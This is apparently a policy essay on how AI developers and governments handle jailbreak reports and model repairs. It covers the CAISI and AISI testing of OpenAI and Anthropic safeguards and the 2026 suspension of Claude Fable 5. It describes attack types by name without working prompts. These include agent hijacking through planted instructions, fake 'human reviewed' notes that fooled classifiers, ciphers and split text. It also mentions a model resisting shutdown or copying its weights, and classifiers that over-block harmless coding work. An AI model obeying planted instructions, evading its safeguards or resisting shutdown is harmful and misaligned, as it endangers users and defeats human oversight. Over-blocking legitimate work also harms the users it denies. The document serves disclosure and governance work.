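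Some people who find vulnerabilities will never report them. Anthropic pays substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, and hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that people are sharing or selling.

In *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored how far the software procedures carry over to AI. They suggested principles for "safeguard bypass" bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and AISI's experience as a judge in a public contest to attack AI agents, according to Professional Security. They thought the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched could help in the way disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for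 AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Developers do not have to follow this advice.

Once a report arrives, the developer tries to reproduce the attack. A software exploit usually works reliably on the version it targets, while a jailbreak may work three times in ten. The affected version may also be unclear, because a developer can update a model several times under the same name and a cloud company may still serve an older copy. The attack may also depend on a tool that one customer has switched on. A useful report therefore gives the date, the settings and the number of attempts as well as the prompts.

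Next the developer has to decide how serious the flaw is, and the industry has no agreed scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a software flaw mainly on whether an attacker can use it to read data, alter it or stop a system from working. Getting a model to explain how to grow a pathogen involves none of these, so the flaw could score close to zero.

A jailbreak's success rate is a poor measure of its severity. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. If each failed attempt also carries a 10% chance of getting the account banned, the chance of succeeding before the ban is only about 34%. With ten accounts, the chance is about 99%. Severity therefore depends on the developer's account checks as well as on the model. It also depends on how much harm one success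 could do.

Other developers may also need to know about a vulnerability. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. In December 2021, companies around the world had to deal with a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, but its maintainers could write one corrected version for everyone to install. When a jailbreak works on four developers' models, there is no shared component to correct, so each developer has to build its own repair, and the first to publish details exposes the other three.

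Some channels exist for such warnings. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities with one another. In April of that year, the CERT Coordination Center published a notice about two jailbreak techniques that worked on several companies' services. But no organisation has a duty to pass every serious report to every developer it affects, and nobody has a complete list of the people running copies of an open-weight model.

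The person who found a vulnerability is a good choice to test the fix, because someone who has found one way to exploit a model can often guess others. A developer that only reruns the original prompts may conclude that it has fixed the vulnerability when it has only blocked one phrasing.

Publication is the hardest step to carry over from software to AI models. Customers need to hear about a software flaw because many of them have to install the patch themselves. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can repair the service for everyone at once, and a published jailbreak mainly helps people who want to attack other models. That is a good reason to withhold the working prompts, but a short notice giving the type of flaw, the date of the report and the date of the repair would still let outsiders see which developers are slow to fix flaws.

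A finder also has less leverage over a company when publishing the flaw would be dangerous. A researcher can credibly threaten to publish a flaw in a web browser after 90 days. Few would publish a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon just because a company had missed a deadline, and the company knows this. The case for a legal power to order repairs is strongest for the most dangerous flaws, because the threat of publication puts the least pressure on companies to fix them.

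### What CAISI and AISI found in 2025

The best public record of such repairs comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought the product's other protections would prevent attackers from using them.

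CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control computers the agent could reach during the session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

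AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The teams met roughly weekly. AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested again. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It also judged that finding a universal attack set off so many alarms that a real attacker would probably be banned. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI's testers, so they could find flaws that an ordinary attacker would have much more trouble finding.

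Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testing of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. In one attack, the government testers added a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and the classifier let it through. After a more sophisticated attack, Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture because patching only that attack would have left the system open to similar ones.

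| Finding | Found by | Repair | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, combined with agent hijacking | CAISI | OpenAI fixed the product | Within one business day |
| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | AISI | Changes to the product, to policy enforcement and to classifier training | Not published |
| False notes of human review that fooled Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and AISI | Anthropic patched the flaw | Not published |
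| Universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations | CAISI and AISI | Anthropic restructured its safeguards | Not published |
| Ciphers and swapped characters | CAISI and AISI | Anthropic improved detection | Not published |
| Harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces | CAISI and AISI | Anthropic improved its filters | Not published |
| Universal jailbreak refined by an automated system | CAISI and AISI | Anthropic was still using it to improve safeguards | Unfinished in September 2025 |

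Only one entry has a published repair time, and it may have been the easiest to fix. CAISI's attack relied on conventional software flaws in a product that OpenAI fully controlled. Rebuilding a safeguard architecture presumably took much longer. Both companies also chose which findings to describe, and they had little reason to include flaws they couldn't repair in blog posts about successful cooperation.

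Even so, the accounts are decent evidence that voluntary testing leads to repairs when the developer wants them. NIST also described the results as concrete security improvements. But the accounts don't show what happens when a developer thinks a flaw is minor and the government disagrees.

### Dividing the work by what each party controls

A model often reaches its users through several companies. The developer trains it, a cloud company may host it, and another business may build it into a product. Each can fix only the parts it controls.

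| Party | What it controls | What it can do about a flaw | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights and safeguards | Retrain the model, change its filters, warn customers | Tools that customers attach, and downloaded copies |
| Cloud host | Access to the model on its servers | Suspend an account or stop serving a version | The model's behaviour |
| Company building on the model | Tools, permissions and connected data | Remove a permission or require human approval | The weights and the developer's filters |
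| Government | Its own findings and its legal powers | Warn everyone affected, order a repair or restriction | The code and weights themselves |

Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling assistant that reads email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant forward patient records. The software company that built the assistant can stop it from sending records to outside addresses, perhaps the same afternoon. The model's developer can make the model better at ignoring hidden instructions, which takes longer and won't work every time, but would also protect thousands of other products. If the software company doesn't respond, the cloud host can cut off the company's access to the model.

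The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that responsibility for accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. By that rule, the software company should fix the permissions and the developer should fix the model. But while the attack is still going on, somebody has to work out whose repair would cost less, and each has a reason to say the other is responsible.

The main reason to make the developer responsible throughout is to avoid disputes over who must fix a flaw. Anyone who found one would always know where to report it. The developer usually understands the model best, and one repair can protect every customer. If 10,000 companies each had to fix a flaw and 5% of them missed the warning, 500 products would stay open to attack. A developer responsible for the whole system would also have a stronger reason to test how customers use its model before selling it to them.

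Developers can fairly object that this makes them answer for things they can't see or change. For example, a customer with a zero-retention contract may have connected the model to a payroll system without telling anyone. Full responsibility could also lead the developer to prohibit useful tools or demand to inspect its customers' data. Cloud hosts and software companies object when a rule makes them responsible instead, because they can't retrain a model they only rent.

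Car safety law assigns the duty differently. When Takata's airbag inflators proved dangerous, carmakers in the United States had to recall and repair their own cars, although Takata had made the part. A carmaker can install another company's inflator, but a business that has built its product around one model can't repair the model and may be unable to replace it quickly. The same rule would therefore work badly for flaws in the model's weights, though quite well for flaws in permissions and tools.

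A sensible division would make the developer responsible for every report about its model until the flaw is fixed, even if another company has to fix it. The developer would receive the report, work out who controls the faulty part, warn that company and any others affected, and check the fix. The other companies would have to act on the warning by a deadline. If one refused, the developer or cloud host could suspend its access.

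A company that alters the model itself should take on more of the duty to fix vulnerabilities. Under its guidelines, the European Commission already generally treats a business as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the business used more than a third of the original training's computing power to modify it.

### The federal clearinghouse is for other software

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, working with the NSA and other agencies, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. According to the White House, its job is to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", confirm them, and prioritise their repair and the distribution of patches. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

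The clearinghouse handles flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, such as operating systems and the programs that run power stations. Coordination is useful because a capable model can find bugs faster than maintainers can fix them, and several companies may be scanning the same code. The clearinghouse doesn't handle reports of jailbroken chatbots, and the order gives it no power to make a developer change a model.

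A single attack can exploit both kinds of flaw, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent did by combining conventional software flaws with a way of hijacking the model. The clearinghouse could plausibly have handled a report about the software, but its task as worded doesn't cover the hijacking. Adding a desk for model flaws, staffed by CAISI and able to warn several developers at once, would make sense. However, CAISI has no technical staff to spare for it, and developers would want assurances that the agencies wouldn't keep a useful jailbreak for their own spying.

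### Who can order a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal

No federal statute expressly lets an American agency order a developer to repair a model, so officials have improvised. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. The export controls on Mythos and Fable in June went further, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration lifted them at the end of the month.

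Courts can also compel a fix, but slowly. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. A judge in such a case can order changes, but probably long after the model in question has been replaced.

The European Commission has a much clearer power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A provider that doesn't comply with a request risks a fine. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in that dialogue binding.

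This lets the Commission ask for a repair without taking the model off the market, which American officials mostly can't do. But the Article sets no timetable, and an evaluation followed by a dialogue could easily take longer than the flaw lasts. The power also doesn't cover everything a tester might find. For example, a jailbreak that produces insults is hardly a systemic risk.

#### The American bills

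The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) handles recommendations and orders separately. It gives a very large developer 14 days to tell its independent verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The verifier has another seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the developer must report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original findings. The department could order an extra assessment to check the repairs. The penalties in this part of the bill are mainly for failing to cooperate or report, so it's not clear that a developer would face one if it did both on time but repaired nothing.

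The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would go further. An order could suspend a model entirely, restrict only certain users, uses or means of access, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. If a correction could remove the danger, the order would have to describe that correction, so the developer would know how to get the restriction lifted. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer an application to lift it.

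According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90, so together they could keep a model offline for 135 days without a renewal. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, but no court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company might therefore lose more than six weeks of sales to a mistaken order before a judge reviewed it. The bill's rationale is that an imminent catastrophe can't wait for a trial, and the Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to correct the problem first.

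The bill also deals with companies that control only part of the system. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew about the order and acted together with them. A cloud host that kept serving a suspended model would probably be bound too. The order would also cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model unless it said otherwise. Despite this broad wording, it wouldn't remove copies stored on computers abroad.

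Under the July text, these orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another improvised use of export controls for that reason, though an administration could try to justify one on other grounds.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator that offers them to others. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted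 it. It also seems to do little about flaws that testers find before anyone exploits them.

Senators were negotiating a broader draft bill in September. It would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. Depending on the wording, a developer that knowingly left a dangerous flaw unfixed could breach that duty, which would give it a reason to fix the flaw before any official ordered it to.

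#### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also need verified plans for containing a dangerous model, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Wiblin says an independent evaluator would check each plan, and the company would have to test how a shutdown could fail, for example because the model resisted it or had copied its weights elsewhere.

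The state could intervene if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once. The developer could ask a court to suspend it, though the FRONTIER Act would mostly prevent this at the provisional stage. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. They should not be able to keep the whole model offline if adding a filter or disabling one tool would be enough.

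None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin notes that a law passed next year would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could apply immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the shutdown power on due-process grounds and to argue that California is regulating beyond its borders.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who gives the order | When | What it can require | Maximum civil penalty |
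|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | Breach of a provider's duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction | $10 million per violation per day |
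| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Department of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Slowdown or shutdown | $20 million a day |
| California recommendations | Proposal | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of lost control | Shutdown or a less restrictive measure | Not reported |

#### Serious flaws that aren't emergencies

Suppose AISI finds a jailbreak that gets a popular model to help with most kinds of fraud, and the developer promises to look at it in the spring. Many people could lose money, but no single incident is likely to cause $1 billion in damage or kill 50 people, so the American emergency powers would not apply. Even if they did, the developer would know that officials would hesitate to switch off a service that hospitals and banks use every day.

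American car regulators have a milder tool for this kind of case. They can order a manufacturer to notify owners and remedy a safety defect, and the manufacturer generally chooses whether to repair the car, replace it or refund the price. A similar order for AI could set a deadline, let the developer choose the fix, and restrict only the affected function if the developer missed the deadline. Regulators would first need an agreed way to grade the severity of flaws, or the developer could contest every deadline by arguing that its flaw was minor.

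## The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026, a US government order took a released frontier model off the market for the first time. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and it stayed offline for nearly three weeks while the company repaired a flaw in its safeguards. The public record of the case is unusually detailed, though much of it comes from Anthropic.

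### The release and Amazon's report

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the general public, with much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking.

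According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find narrower ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank CNAS, notes that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew the release date in advance and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

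Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

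Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had recently added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. It's therefore hard to say how much of the government's reaction was about the jailbreak.

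### The order of 12 June

On the morning of Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat they did not describe. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. But 90 minutes is far too short to retrain and test a safeguard, so Anthropic had little choice but to remove them.

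Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, leaving its older models available.

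The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that Lutnick gave no details of his concern.

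Both accounts could be broadly true. A company that has seen no convincing evidence may decline to withdraw its main product, and officials convinced of the danger may take that as a refusal to act. Even some critics of the order thought Anthropic had handled the day badly. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi called the whole affair about as stupid as it could have been, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

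### How serious the flaw was

The government was concerned because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. A gap in those safeguards could therefore matter even if the first output it allowed was harmless. Sacks argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter.

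Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had unlocked no unusual capability. It reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon may have found the same thing. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Amazon's tests found the behaviour in every frontier model it tried, including Amazon's own.

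Many security researchers took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatories within two days, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and eventually over 100. The signatories argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use other models. SC Media quotes them as calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

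The evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the technique produced. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and officials offered no public evidence to the contrary. But running Amazon's examples on other models can't rule out that another week of work with the technique would have produced something more serious. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the shutdown prevented an attack.

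The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion when the two discussed the Fable jailbreak.

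### An export control on a running model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a tool of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls. BIS normally controls a technology by publishing a rule, but it can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. BIS had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The order could reach people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country.

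Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers had seen these tools used before, but not on a model that customers were already accessing over the internet. Those customers send prompts and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters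 thought BIS lacked that power.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's legal framework at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as an export. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers.

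The government could also argue that customers can extract a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this argument because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make providing access to a model one.

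The order's reach was also new. The military-intelligence regulation applies to a set list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is a letter to Lutnick from four House members, two from each party, who asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, what evidence he had, and what would persuade him to lift the restriction. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

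Legion, a legal technology start-up that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority. A week later the department withdrew the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted without settling whether the order had been legal.

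### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but talks broke off two days later without a deal. On 18 June, Politico reported that an agreement was being worked out, and an Anthropic executive said he expected the models back within days. Both models were still offline that evening.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, but it could return sooner because the government could choose its users, while Fable 5 would be open to anyone.

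Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. According to his letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the testers, and provide computing power for government research. Most of these promises concern future models and have little to do with the flaw Amazon found.

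### The repair

Fable 5's main protection against misuse for hacking is a set of classifiers. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic believed that Amazon's technique had bypassed the block only for requests within this margin, and that the more dangerous behaviour was still blocked.

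To repair the flaw, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the rest, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Someone who tries 100 times could have about a 63% chance of getting at least one partial answer. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and attackers will try variations.

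CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Because of the June halt on CAISI's publications, the public has only Anthropic's summary. If the praise covered the old safeguards too, as Anthropic's wording suggests, it's harder to see why a gap in them justified taking the model away from every customer.

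The repair made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish a false-alarm rate from before or after the change. The closest figure comes from *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which reported in August that an update to a different classifier had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. This suggests that a cautious first version can block far more than it needs to, but it doesn't show how often the coding classifier was wrong. After Fable 5's return, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were still getting in defenders' way.

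Opus 4.8, which now answers the blocked requests, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. A user blocked by the new classifier could presumably get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards prevented it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the repair did little to keep this particular help from attackers. It may still have been worthwhile if someone could have developed the technique into something worse, because the classifier's wider margin would make that harder.

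### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the dispute came from the lack of an agreed severity scale. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. CNAS had proposed a similar set of criteria a few days earlier.

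| Anthropic's criterion | What raises the score | Closest CNAS criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond their existing tools | Unlocks |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | None |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Diffusion |
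| None | It works in long agent tasks, not just single exchanges | Depth |

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. The finding in Amazon's report would get that rating if other models could do everything the report described. Sacks's description of a cyberweapon would put it near the top for capability gain. A shared scale would not have made the two sides agree, but they would have known to try the same tasks on other available models. That test would probably have taken much less time than Fable 5 spent offline.

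Like any measure of uplift, this score falls as existing tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of the Log4j flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for a single known bug. For broader abilities, however, help with an attack could score lower each year simply because more models offer it, even if the victims suffer just as much. Several of those who wrote the draft also have a stake in the result, since they would be grading their own products.

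CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA grade the jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, and choose a response to match the risk. That response could be a patch, identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, closing public access. This would be fairer to companies than a decision based on a few phone calls, but CAISI would need more staff to do it quickly.

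### Repair time and the missing procedure

The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on the nineteenth day. That period included the negotiations and CAISI's testing, and Anthropic has not said when the new classifier was ready, so it can't be compared directly with the one business day OpenAI took to fix CAISI's findings in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. It also doesn't show how long it would take to fix a universal jailbreak, since that would probably require much deeper changes than a classifier aimed at one technique. A company on better terms with the White House might have got its model back sooner or avoided the suspension altogether.

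To hear about such flaws early, Anthropic has since promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it has opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the programme's terms, which let researchers submit findings without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay researchers, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical jailbreaks.

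The government has made less visible progress on a procedure. The voluntary programme in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the shutdown, covers access before release but not flaws found afterwards. When a House member asked about Jassy's call, Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He did not describe a standard that a developer could check its model against. It was unclear on 30 June which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

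Without a standard, other developers have to guess what will get a model pulled. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, a broader kind of flaw than the one Anthropic described, yet GPT-5.5 was still on the market in June. The administration would presumably answer that GPT-5.5 is less capable at hacking than Mythos. That distinction is reasonable, but officials had not published how capable a model must be before it matters. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary route. OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners on 26 June, at the government's request.

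## Why a deployed model is hard to patch

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June by training a new classifier to screen requests to the model. As far as the company has said, it did not change the model itself. Developers often repair models from the outside like this, because nobody knows how to correct one behaviour inside a model without risking changes to others.

A bug in ordinary software is usually in a particular place. If a web form lets strangers read a customer database, a programmer can find the code that handles the form, rewrite it, and test the parts of the program that depend on it. The old attack then fails every time on any copy that has the new code.

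A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a single parameter can affect a great many answers. When a jailbreak gets a model to explain something dangerous, the developer can't point to the few parameters responsible, as a programmer might point to faulty lines of code. More training can make the bad answer rarer, but it changes many parameters at once. The developer then has to test the model to find out what else changed, and no test can cover every possible prompt.

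Customers often want the same ability that makes a model dangerous. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model that knew nothing about such toxins would be safer, but worse at pharmacology. Developers therefore usually try to control who gets an answer and for what purpose, which is harder than deleting the knowledge.

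### The available repairs

The table lists the main repairs, roughly from quickest to slowest. Some of the times come from actual cases and the rest are estimates. None includes the time needed to discover the flaw.

| Repair | Time | What it fixes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Minutes | One attacker's access | An innocent customer's service |
| Changed instructions | Hours | A general habit, such as flattery | Tone and behaviour in unrelated answers |
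| Limits on tools | Hours to days | The damage a misused or hijacked agent can do | Customers' automated work |
| Withdrawal | Hours | All use on servers the developer controls | Every product built on the model |
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Flaws that the latest update introduced | Improvements from the same update |
| New or retrained classifier | A day to several weeks | A known type of attack or content | Harmless requests that look similar |
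| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | A tendency in the model itself | Other abilities and existing refusals |
| Retraining | Months | Flaws that go back to the original training | Products that rely on the old model's behaviour |

Banning accounts works best against attacks that need many attempts, but it leaves the flaw in place, so the next person who uses the same prompt gets the same answer. Once a jailbreak is posted on a public forum, too many accounts use it for the developer to ban them all.

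Most products put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, in front of every conversation. A developer can rewrite it within hours, and every user gets the new version. But the model processes the instructions as just more text alongside the attacker's, so they are a weak defence against someone trying to get around them.

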